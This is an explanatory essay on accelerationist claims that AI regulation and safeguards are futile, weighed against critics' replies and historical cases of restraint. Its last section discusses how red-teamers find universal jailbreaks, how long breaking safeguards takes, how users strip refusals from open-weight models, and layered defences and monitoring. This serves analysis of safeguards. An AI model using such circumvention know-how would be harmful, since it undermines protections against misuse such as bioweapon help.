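# Accelerationist arguments that AI regulation and safety measures are futile or slow progress, and the replies to them

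## Who argues that AI regulation is futile or harmful, and what do they claim?

Accelerationists hold that people should build advanced AI as fast as possible, and that governments should drop most rules meant to slow or put conditions on that work. The view has roots in philosophy written in Britain in the 1990s. It became an online movement in 2022, and since January 2025 arguments very close to it have guided US AI policy. Some defenders think nothing can stop the technology, so a law against it is a waste of effort. Others think a law could stop it and that people would then die of diseases AI might have cured, and quite a few seem to make both arguments.

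A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time; Mythos 5, from the American company Anthropic, was one in the summer of 2026. Developers train such a model by feeding a large amount of data through a network of numbers, called parameters, and repeatedly adjusting them to improve the output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Several laws use it as a rough proxy for how dangerous a model might be, because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. An open-weight model is one whose finished parameters the developer has published, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies.

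A safeguard is a technical measure in a model or service that limits what it will do, such as training a chatbot to refuse to help with a bioweapon. A safety requirement is a developer's duty, under the law or its own policy, to test a model, secure it, report on it or hold it back. American developers once had to share safety test results with the federal government. The second Trump administration cancelled that requirement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

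### From Nick Land to the White House

Nick Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. He described markets and machines as a single self-reinforcing process, a kind of intelligence in its own right, that nobody controlled and that was dissolving human institutions. Land welcomed this process, and a critic later named this attitude accelerationism. He also became a reference point for neoreaction, whose followers want to replace liberal democracy with something like monarchy, as Nadia Asparouhova recounts in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*.

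Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is younger and jokier. It formed during the pandemic in late-night voice chats among engineers who felt smothered by their employers and were tired of hearing that their work did harm. A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, in what he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost". In December 2023, Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a theoretical physicist by training who had quit a machine-learning job at a large technology company to start his own. The group's name pokes fun at effective altruism, a utilitarian movement that aims to do the most good and overlaps heavily with AI safety. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published under the name beff, grounds the programme in thermodynamics, claiming that the universe favours whatever captures and spends more energy. A footnote names Land as a forerunner in treating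 capitalism as a form of intelligence.

The movement found a position to define itself against in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people, many of them AI researchers, initially signed it. e/acc gained the support of the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator. Some members value safety work. The New Atlantis quotes Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, calling "reliability engineering" valuable, but he and Jezos object to fear as the main guide to innovation. In an informal poll, followers split roughly evenly between left and right.

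Andreessen brought these ideas into the politics of investors. He co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) lists both Land and Beff Jezos among his "patron saints". He borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" but uses it optimistically, writing that the machine "works for us". His list of enemies includes central planning, "trust and safety", regulatory capture (firms shaping the rules that govern them to their own advantage) and the precautionary principle (roughly, that a credible threat of serious harm justifies restrictions before anyone has proved the harm). Andreessen says his is "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Meyer (2023) disagrees in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and the list of enemies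 makes Andreessen's claim hard to believe. By October 2026 the head of Andreessen's firm was advising President Trump on science and technology.

The founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate every job in the economy, previously worked at Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures and forecasts AI progress. Their departure upset people who had considered them allies. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called one of them "a traitor". Their essay *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes an economic argument rather than a thermodynamic one. It claims that somebody will build any technology that gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage, so people can only choose whether to hurry it along or wait for others to build it.

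Accelerationists disagree about whether people can steer technological progress. Barnett and colleagues think the course of civilisation is, to a first approximation, "predetermined by hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives". Andreessen also wants faster progress, but he would presumably disagree with that premise. His manifesto closes with a line from the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is "open, not predetermined".

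David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the first White House "AI and crypto czar", made acceleration a national strategy. He wanted to beat China by keeping Washington out of the industry's way. "We've got to let the private sector cook," he told an audience in June 2025, according to FedScoop's *White House AI czar on race with China*. He said it would count as winning if American technology made up, say, 80% of the world's computing power in five years. Vice President J.D. Vance had told an international summit that February that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* reports his remark alongside similar retreats in Britain and the European Union. Trump repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In December 2025 he signed an order aimed at blocking state AI laws, and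 in September 2026 he had the heads of leading companies sign a 308-word voluntary safety pact.

A strategy built on national advantage can lead a government to intervene when intervention seems to serve that advantage. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan page, reports that Trump's Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, and that the company blocked all users because it couldn't check anyone's citizenship. According to the same page, Sacks kept arguing his case after leaving the czar post in March 2026, and after the Democrats won the midterm elections in November he called it "100%" certain that they would make a major push for AI legislation.

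Different evidence would weaken each of these arguments. Hardly any evidence could weaken Land's argument or the thermodynamic part of e/acc. Andreessen's argument would be weaker if industries with strict safety rules turned out to innovate about as well as the rest. The argument from Barnett and colleagues would be weaker if humanity had left a technology alone for good even though it offered a decisive advantage. Sacks's argument depends on the claim that rules, rather than something else, would make America lose its lead.

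### The five claims

People tend to run the following claims together, though anyone can accept one and reject the others.

1. AI cannot be stopped. Where a technology brings large and fast advantages, write Barnett and colleagues, "efforts to prevent its development will fail". They concede that delaying the technology or regulating its use may be possible. So the claim, in their hands, is about whether advanced AI arrives and much less about when.

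2. Rules cannot be enforced. A government may pass a strict law and still lack the knowledge and reach to make it hold. The e/acc notes have the most sweeping version: imperfect information makes "accurately controlling a dynamically shifting chaotic process practically impossible". This is a statement about steering whole societies, and a tax inspector might reasonably shrug at it. A more concrete version concerns things that copy easily. Barnett and colleagues recall that the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and had to give up within five years, because the software had spread across the internet. Open-weight models are the obvious parallel.

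3. Safety requirements slow progress. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," writes Andreessen, who goes on to call the resulting deaths a form of murder. Sacks prefers the image of a queue. A federal AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", he wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) reported, after the offices where Americans wait for their driving licences.

4. Law always lags. By the time legislators have defined a system and agreed on a rule for it, engineers have moved on to another. The nearest thing in the founding texts of e/acc is beff's remark that in the long run "an adaptive system would start outperforming a static one". He has societies in mind, but the step from there to statutes is short. The speed itself is common ground. David Robinson, until recently a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the time between model generations "is measured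 in weeks", and he was arguing for binding law.

5. Early rules entrench incumbents and bad choices. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported. For bad choices the standard exhibit is nuclear power. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle for holding it back and calls the result perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime.

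Sacks opposes an approval process for AI, but a post of his implies that he does not think AI is unstoppable. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces the reply that Sacks posted, "go ahead". He argued that the two companies are the frontier, so they can slow it whenever they like, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is for them to agree not to build it. He thought China very unlikely to join a global agreement. He objected to an approval process, and to companies that he thought wanted one for their own benefit.

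### The critics

The critics are also divided. Some, including PauseAI US and Abdul El-Sayed, want a halt. El-Sayed won a Senate seat in Michigan in November 2026 after calling for "a pause in AI frontier development" and for an agency with the power to block releases and order shutdowns. Others, now including Amodei and Altman, want pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up.

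A third group wants AI regulated like other industries. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, says that governments should enforce existing laws against current harms, and it regards the inevitability of AI as a story that suits the industry. Like Sacks, but from the opposite side of the debate, it alleges regulatory capture, saying that the focus on human extinction let companies help write their own safety standards.

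Finally, some writers dispute the economics or the history. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects the determinism of the Mechanize essay and argues that societies can favour some technologies over others. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, accepts that China is closing the gap but denies that American regulation is the reason.

### Can a rule be both powerless and ruinous?

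In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman sorted two centuries of objections to the French Revolution, universal suffrage and the welfare state into three types. The perversity objection is that a reform will have the opposite of its intended effect. The futility objection is that it will change nothing, because deeper laws of society prevent it. The jeopardy objection is that it may succeed but puts at risk something valuable that people already have.

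Accelerationists use all three objections. The claims that AI cannot be stopped and that rules cannot be enforced are futility objections. The claim that regulation slows progress is a jeopardy objection, as is Sacks's prediction in November 2026 that a federal AI regulator would end in a "surveillance and censorship state". Sacks also makes a perversity objection. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reports his warning that "an FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves medicines, could hand the technology to China, so that a rule meant to make Americans safer would leave them less safe.

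Hirschman noticed that the futility and jeopardy arguments conflict. A reform too weak to change anything should also be too weak to do damage, yet people often raise both objections to the same reform. He also found that progressives have their own futility argument, that history is on their side and resistance is pointless. Accelerationists resemble both progressives and opponents of reform, since they oppose a legal reform in the name of a technological revolution. This doesn't refute them, because some reforms do fail and some do backfire. Hirschman's categories only show which arguments to be careful about combining.

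Part of the contradiction arises because different people make the conflicting claims. But the e/acc notes include both, stating within a few lines of each other that top-down control is practically impossible and that over-regulation "slows down progress".

Regulation can be both futile and harmful if it burdens the developers who obey it without stopping anyone else. Suppose the United States made every developer wait six months for approval before releasing a frontier model. American companies that complied would release six months late, but an equally skilled foreign competitor would release on schedule, and someone running an altered open-weight model at home would be unaffected. The dangerous capability would reach the world just as soon as it would have without the rule. Regulation could entrench large companies in the same way, on a smaller scale, if a company with a large legal department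 could comply easily but a startup would be driven out of business.

This position is respectable, but it assumes that somebody outside the rule can do the work about as fast. Sacks said in June 2026 that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China". If that was right, a six-month wait imposed on the leaders would have delayed the frontier for everybody by about six months, because nobody else had reached it. Any lead worth protecting would therefore let a rule have some effect, at least until the others caught up.

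On this reading, regulation also does less harm. If AI arrives on schedule whatever the law says, so do the cures it makes possible, and those who obey the law lose only market share or national standing. That loss still supports Sacks's argument, because national standing is his concern. But Andreessen argues that delaying AI will cause deaths, and those deaths would happen only if rules delayed AI for everyone, which would mean that the rules work.

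Barnett and colleagues can also consistently argue that rules can postpone advanced AI but never prevent it, and that postponement is bad. But they would then be conceding that rules can cause a delay, which is all the advocates of pacing are asking for. The two sides would still disagree about whether the safety work done during the delay would be worth receiving AI's benefits later.

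## Will advanced AI be built whatever anyone decides?

People who call advanced AI inevitable could mean that somebody will build it eventually, that its date is fixed, that its form is fixed, or that nobody can affect how safe it turns out to be. Proving one of these claims would not prove the others. Barnett and colleagues make the most developed case for inevitability, but they shift between these claims. They write that humanity will end up with "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" and by much the same route, whatever it chooses, which is a claim about existence and form. They accept that the date can change, since they say that people who obstruct progress "only delay the inevitable". They also urge people to hasten automation, which would be pointless if nobody could change when it comes.

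### The tech tree

Barnett and colleagues start their argument from the way inventions depend on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. They call this web of dependencies the tech tree, and they claim that people discover it rather than design it.

Barnett and colleagues first cite simultaneous invention as evidence. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day, 14 February 1876. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that one-off discoveries were the ones that needed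 explaining. They argue that AI fits this pattern. They infer from Nvidia's revenues that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 existed only from about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Barnett and colleagues also point to civilisations that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a society that had developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. It nevertheless had irrigation, street grids, the number zero, currency, tax officials and professional soldiers. They conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and that societies end up finding it.

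Simultaneous invention shows that individual inventors are dispensable. If Bell had gone into another trade, the world would have had Gray's telephone. By the same reasoning, one company that gives up AI research for moral reasons probably won't prevent others from developing the technology. But every inventor on the list had good reason to do the work, and no law banned telephones or aluminium. The cases are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a rule binds all inventors at once.

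Inventions also don't always quickly follow the discoveries that make them possible. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though the incentive was very strong. Around 1930, bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

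Drago disputes the claim about civilisations. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never on carts, although they had roads and used slaves to carry loads. The Romans made durable concrete, but people then lost the recipe for nearly two thousand years. One obvious reply is that everyone has wheels and concrete now, but Drago calls this unfalsifiable because any gap in the record can then count as a delay. He's right about that, and his objection weakens any argument that moves from the claim that advanced AI will exist some day to a claim about this century, though it leaves the first claim intact.

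### The test of substitutes

An obvious objection is that societies have restrained some technologies. Barnett and colleagues reply that restraint is easy where a substitute does the job about as well for about the same money. A country that gives up nuclear power, for example, can burn coal or gas. They say the real test of whether humanity can control technology is how it handles technologies that offer something unique, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built and kept despite efforts to stop them. They place AI in the same category because a machine can in principle perform any task, so a nation that refuses AI will fall far behind the rest.

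Drago objects that this narrows the claim that technologies appear when their time comes, so that it now covers only those with a decisive advantage. Worse, he thinks the advantage is judged by the result, so that whatever people left unbuilt can't have been decisive. But people can often judge an advantage beforehand, and the objection would be fatal only if they couldn't. In August 1945, for example, it was already clear that atomic bombs were useful. The test is therefore fair if people apply it before they look at the outcome, but it leaves very few cases to reason from.

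Barnett and colleagues also argue that competition will, in the long run, favor AI that fully automates work over the AI many people hope for, which would assist workers without replacing them. In their example, a worker with a better vacuum cleaner must still be present to clean a room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

Drago's counterexample is renewable energy. It couldn't compete with coal for a long time, and governments and investors funded it until it could. He sees the same pattern in the history of AI. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret would have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return. Drago claims that choices like these brought general AI decades closer. The figure is a guess, but accelerationists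 can't easily deny that people's choices affect when general AI arrives, since they believe their own efforts speed it up. If so, withholding money and talent can delay it.

### The argument from thermodynamics

beff gets to inevitability by way of physics. The physicist Jeremy England studied how matter rearranges itself when an outside source keeps feeding it energy, and found a tendency, called dissipative adaptation, towards arrangements that absorb more of the energy and give it off as heat. beff's claim that the universe favours whatever captures and spends more energy rests on this work. On this account life is good at doing so, intelligence makes life better at it, and capitalism is a larger intelligence that does it better still. Higher forms of intelligence will come to dominate because the statistics favour them, and effective accelerationists should follow "the will of the universe".

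The LessWrong essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's mathematics but rejects the conclusions e/acc draws from it. The mathematics builds on a relation that G. E. Crooks published in 1999. A process that releases entropy S (roughly, disorder, in suitable units) into its surroundings is e^S times as likely as its exact reverse. For example, billiard balls roll to a stop and warm the cloth a little, but the cloth never gives the heat back and sets them rolling again, because e^S is enormous.

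England extended this relation to compare two possible end states of the same system. Four things decide which is likelier:

- how close each state is to thermal equilibrium, with the closer one favoured;
- how easily the system could find its way back from each, with the easier return favoured;
- how much work the system dissipates on the way there, on average, with more dissipation favoured;
- how much that dissipation varies between one route and another, with consistency favoured.

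e/acc relies on the dissipation term, which settles the matter only if the others are equal. They seldom are. Sunlight that falls on bare soil ends up as heat just as surely as sunlight that falls on a tree, so dissipation gives the tree no advantage. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but much nearer the Sun, and it takes in and gives off roughly the same total amount of solar energy. It has no life. The theory also requires an outside source of work, and the universe as a whole doesn't have one, as far as anyone knows. If producing entropy were the point of it all, bacteria would be an inefficient way to go about it. Dropping their food into a black hole would produce vastly more.

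Even where the tendency holds, it doesn't determine how fast change happens. England's equation includes the time available, and a system may need longer than the age of the universe to move from one state to another. A fifty-year ban on advanced AI would be consistent with the equation. beff seems to accept this in practice, because one stated goal of e/acc is to help the process accelerate.

People also can't work out what is good from a physical tendency. As the essay points out, infant death was common in nature, and people were right to fight it. Nobody can choose whether to obey gravity, so if people can choose whether to follow the will of the universe, it can't be much of a law. The remaining argument is that intelligence is useful and useful things tend to spread, which is Barnett and colleagues' economic argument without the equations.

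### Controls that failed

Barnett and colleagues describe several failed attempts to control technology. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing presses, but Protestantism spread anyway. Britain's Parliament began banning the export of industrial machinery in the 1770s, but smugglers carried the designs to Europe and the United States. By the time Parliament ended the bans in 1843, Britain's competitors had their own factories.

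Encryption is the most recent case and the closest to AI. In the 1990s the United States government classed strong encryption software as a munition, which made exporting it illegal without a licence. It also promoted the Clipper Chip, a device that would have encrypted phone calls but left the government a way to listen. The history is a little messier than the five-year collapse that Barnett and colleagues describe, because the White House announced Clipper in 1993 and had dropped it by 1996, but most of the export limits lasted until 2000. Investigators pursued Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the best-known encryption program, for three years and never charged him. The government still clearly lost, which helps the accelerationists. A single country will struggle to contain a capability once it exists as a file that anyone can copy.

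These cases give accelerationists less support on whether AI will exist. Britain wanted to have the machines while others went without, and the American government wanted strong encryption for its own use, so neither was trying to forgo the technology. The cases show that monopolies leak, which suggests that keeping a finished model inside one country would be hard. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if the leading countries agreed not to build something. Monopolies can also leak slowly. China kept the secret of silk-making from reaching the West for centuries, even though anyone who stole it could have made a fortune, but secrets travelled more slowly then.

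Nuclear weapons are a harder case for the critics, because here states did try to agree. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union followed in 1949, and Britain, France and China had joined them by 1964. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea came later. This history strongly supports the accelerationist claim that somebody would build the bomb. But only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and many others with the money and physicists to build them have chosen not to. South Africa built a handful of bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory. The world's stockpile is well below its Cold War peak, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. States have shown considerable restraint in acquiring and using these weapons, even though the technology has no substitute.

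The history of biological weapons also offers evidence for both sides. The United States renounced them in 1969, and an international treaty banned them in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, then secretly ran a huge programme for years. Grace includes biological weapons among the technologies that people have held back, but adds that they may not be very useful, in which case giving them up is weak evidence that people would hold back a more useful technology.

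### Technologies people left alone

Human cloning looks like the best case for restraint, and Barnett and colleagues call it a "genuine counterexample" before explaining why it doesn't worry them. Nobody is known to have cloned a person in the thirty years since Dolly the sheep was born in 1996. Grace finds it striking that very different countries have held back from cloning and from altering human genes without any explicit agreement, even though either might make a country more competitive. A scientist in China went to prison for editing the genes of babies.

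Accelerationists reply that cloning offers only distant benefits. A cloned genius takes about twenty years to grow up, and Barnett and colleagues estimate that a country would wait many decades, if not centuries, for a meaningful advantage. They expect AI to bring benefits far sooner. This seems right, so cloning shows only that governments can forgo a distant benefit for a generation, not that they would forgo a large and immediate one. A similar delay for AI, if possible, would still be much longer than most advocates of pacing have asked for.

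Grace lists more cases in which people held back a technology. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s until the 2000s, while the bacterium was killing around 500,000 people a year worldwide. Researchers who had learned to splice DNA organised a moratorium in the 1970s and then met at Asilomar in California to write guidelines, which prohibited certain experiments. The research resumed and became an industry. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for a short pause in which scientists settle how to proceed, but not for stopping a technology.

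Grace's group, AI Impacts, has tried to collect such cases more systematically. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which someone expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up because it would have harmed others. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes case studies by its researcher Jeffrey Heninger on nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers on purpose to test a treatment. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of geoengineering at one to ten trillion dollars a year by the middle of the century.

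These examples refute the idea that people build whatever is valuable, but they are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about competition. A country that delays a vaccine loses lives, but it doesn't fall behind a rival. A country that used geoengineering would share the cooler climate with everyone else and would be blamed for any drought that followed. Many of the cases also involved a visible disaster or a harm that was easy to picture, and a single national regulator could act alone. Permanently stopping AI would require many countries to act together, at great expense, before anything had gone badly enough to convince everyone. No case on Grace's list combines all of those difficulties.

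Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, even though many at the time thought them inevitable. He counts about 160 candidates but warns that many of them still need investigation, so the count is provisional.

Counts of abandoned technologies can be biased in both directions. An abandoned technology has no users, industry or museum, and if it was a weapon the records may be secret, whereas a failed ban leaves a famous product. Anyone who reasons from the technologies around them will therefore underrate restraint. We know that penicillin was late only because it eventually came. But someone who looks for restraint is likely to find too much of it. They might, for example, attribute the electric car's loss to the petrol car early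 in the twentieth century to culture and masculinity, when the batteries were also bad. Some technologies they count as abandoned may also just not have arrived yet, as Barnett and colleagues suspect of cloning.

### Would building it be an advantage?

The inevitability argument assumes that whoever builds advanced AI will gain by it. Grace doubts that this holds if the AI is dangerous enough. She observes that almost nobody in the world eats sand, and that no treaty is needed to prevent it.

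Grace makes the point with a toy model. Two players each decide whether to build. Building uses up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each player then does better by building, whatever the other does, and the result is a classic arms race. Now suppose that any building brings a probability p of a catastrophe, in which both players lose ten units and neither takes anything from the other. Building alone is then worth 9 − 20p on average, which is better than the zero from neither building only if p is below 45%. If the other player is going to build anyway, joining in is worth −1 − 10p and staying out is worth −10, so joining in makes sense until p reaches 90%. Between 45% and 90%, each player wants to do whatever the other does. Grace uses 50% as her example and stresses that she made the numbers up.

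In the model, the pressure to build depends on how dangerous the builders think AI is, and people can change their minds about that. But the model doesn't obviously favour the critics. Grace reported in 2022 that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%, and with her numbers, a player who believed that would build.

### Believing that it is inevitable

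If the builders' beliefs matter, so does the belief that advanced AI is inevitable. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) treat this belief as a philosophical position about history rather than a finding about technology. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. They argue that anyone certain that AGI will soon transform society must be sure that a non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that the patterns of the distant past will continue, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They don't think science can prove any of these. They recall that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

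This criticism applies much more strongly to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom Fisher and Severini discuss at length, than to Barnett and colleagues, whose argument relies on incentives and needs no exponential curve. Fisher and Severini's second point does apply to the Mechanize essay. People who believe that AGI is coming feel immense pressure to get there first. If AGI does become inevitable, Fisher and Severini write, a large part of the reason will be that enough powerful competitors believed it was. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) begins with a similar remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people think it does, and that belief has consequences.

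Drago also thinks it is convenient to believe that advanced AI is inevitable. He says somebody who really thought an outcome inevitable wouldn't need to do anything. Yet Marx called the revolution a law of history and wrote a pamphlet to bring it about, and the Mechanize essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. Drago's argument goes slightly too far, because a person can consistently believe that AI is certain to come and want it sooner, unless they also believe the date is fixed. But it is still odd to advertise for engineers while suggesting that their choices make no difference.

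A more hopeful reply is that humanity could get better at acting together. The Mechanize essay compares humanity to a stream that nobody steers, but better forecasting, stronger institutions and perhaps AI tools that help governments negotiate might let it choose which technologies to develop. That would undermine complete determinism. Whether it would help with AI depends on how soon it happened. If civilisation needs a century or more to become that coordinated, and advanced AI needs a decade or two, the coordination will come too late to affect whether AI is built.

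### Existence, date, form and safety

The accelerationists have the stronger argument on whether advanced AI will eventually be built. Preventing it permanently would require every capable country to hold back indefinitely. There is no clear historical case of people permanently giving up a technology that promised a quick and overwhelming advantage. With few cases to judge from, this evidence is far from conclusive, but even Grace writes that we "probably aren't going to avoid AGI forever".

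The Mechanize essay and its critics agree that the date when advanced AI arrives isn't fixed, but how far anyone could move it is much less certain. Grace concedes that huge efforts might delay it by only a couple of years, though she notes that regulation and public distaste often slow things by much more. She also objects to treating a temporary delay as no delay at all. Whether the benefits of postponing AI would outweigh the harms is a separate, moral question.

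The form that advanced AI will take is partly undecided. Competition probably does push towards AI that can work without people, as the example of the cleaning robots suggests, but the order in which different capabilities arrive and who controls them are still open. Drago says there is no reason why tools for attacking computers must come before tools for defending them: "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields." *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the Mechanize essay by a self-described technodeterminist, uses the end of the British Empire to make a similar point. Britain was too small to keep running its colonies and was bound to lose them eventually. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. All three became independent, but how it happened mattered to the people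 who lived through it.

The argument from inevitability is weakest when applied to safety. Two engineers ran the first jet engines within a month of each other, but that coincidence doesn't determine how often airliners crash. Someone could accept everything Barnett and colleagues say about the tech tree and still think that developers can choose what they test, what they secure and what they train a model to refuse. An accelerationist who calls those efforts futile needs to argue separately that the safeguards don't work.

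## Do safeguards built into AI models hold?

A government can order a developer to put safeguards into a model, but the order achieves little if anyone who wants to can get round them. Developers mostly rely on five kinds:

- Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. The developer rewards refusals while adjusting the parameters, so the habit ends up inside the model.
- Classifiers are separate models that screen what a user asks and what the main model answers. Their job is to catch whatever refusal training lets through.
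- Data filtering takes dangerous material out of the text a model learns from, so that the model never picks up the knowledge.
- Staged access means giving a capable model to vetted users before the public gets it, or instead. OpenAI sorts security professionals into tiers by how far it trusts them and what they need, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026).
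- Monitoring means watching how people use a model, so that the company can ban accounts and repair weaknesses. Developers also monitor the model itself by reading its chain of thought, the working notes it writes on the way to an answer.

Most of these exist to stop people misusing a model, whereas chain-of-thought monitoring mainly looks for a model doing something nobody asked for.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an experiment that helps explain why developers build safeguards. Non-experts tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, and those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with those who had only the internet. A feasible protocol is still far from a weapon, but CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*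 reports that Anthropic banned accounts after finding that people had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Monitoring caught those users, but the number it missed is unknown.

### The case that safeguards are futile

Accelerationists can build a strong case from the testers' own findings. AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. Open-weight models are even harder to safeguard, because users can cheaply remove the refusals and don't have to run the classifiers, and the developer can't fix copies it doesn't control. These models also catch up with the best closed ones within months, so a capability that a company restricts will soon be free to download without the restrictions. Until then, the safeguards mostly inconvenience honest customers, since a determined attacker can get around them.

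Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, applies this reasoning to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations. He wrote it the same week that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned about AI-driven attacks. In his reading, the agencies no longer believe that anyone can keep such capabilities from malicious actors.

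The International AI Safety Report 2026, a large review of the scientific evidence, also concedes much of this. According to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the report finds that safeguards are improving but have significant limitations, and that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace.

The critics accept nearly all of these facts but dispute the conclusion that imperfect safeguards are useless. Whether that conclusion holds depends on how much work it takes to get past a safeguard and how long open-weight models take to catch up.

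### How much work it takes

AISI's experts pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. They timed how long it took them to find one for requests about biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

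This is a real improvement, but the comparison covers only two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas. The 10 minutes also covered finding and applying a weakness that somebody had already published, while the seven hours covered developing a new one. Seven hours is therefore the time the first attacker needs. If that attacker publishes the result, anyone else can copy it in minutes until the developer repairs the weakness. Much of the value of a seven-hour safeguard depends on how quickly the developer notices that someone has broken it.

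Progress has also been very uneven. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on a standard capability benchmark with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship (an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort and money developers put into their defences. This counts against the futility claim, because wasted effort would not produce such differences.

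The *International AI Safety Report* update on technical safeguards (Bengio et al., 2025) reports that skilled attackers who get 10 attempts succeed about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success, since 0.93^10 is roughly a half. A company that banned attackers after three attempts would then cut their success rate from 50% to about 19%. Real attackers learn from their failures and open new accounts, so the true benefit is probably smaller. Still, the calculation shows how an imperfect safeguard and a monitoring team can stop more attacks together than either would alone.

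Developers call layering safeguards "defence in depth", and how well it works depends on how often the layers miss the same requests. Suppose refusal training misses 10% of harmful requests and a classifier also misses 10%. If the failures are independent, only 1% of harmful requests get past both layers. If both miss the same requests, the second layer adds nothing and 10% still get through. When each layer misses a share p and the correlation between their failures is r, the share missed by both is p² + r × p(1 − p). In this example, a correlation of 0.5 would let 5.5% through.

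Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of r for a real system. It is unlikely to be zero, because attackers search for a request that beats every layer at once. AISI's experts found such attacks on systems with several layers. But those systems were also the ones that took hours to break, so the extra layers had some effect.

### What the open-weight lag buys

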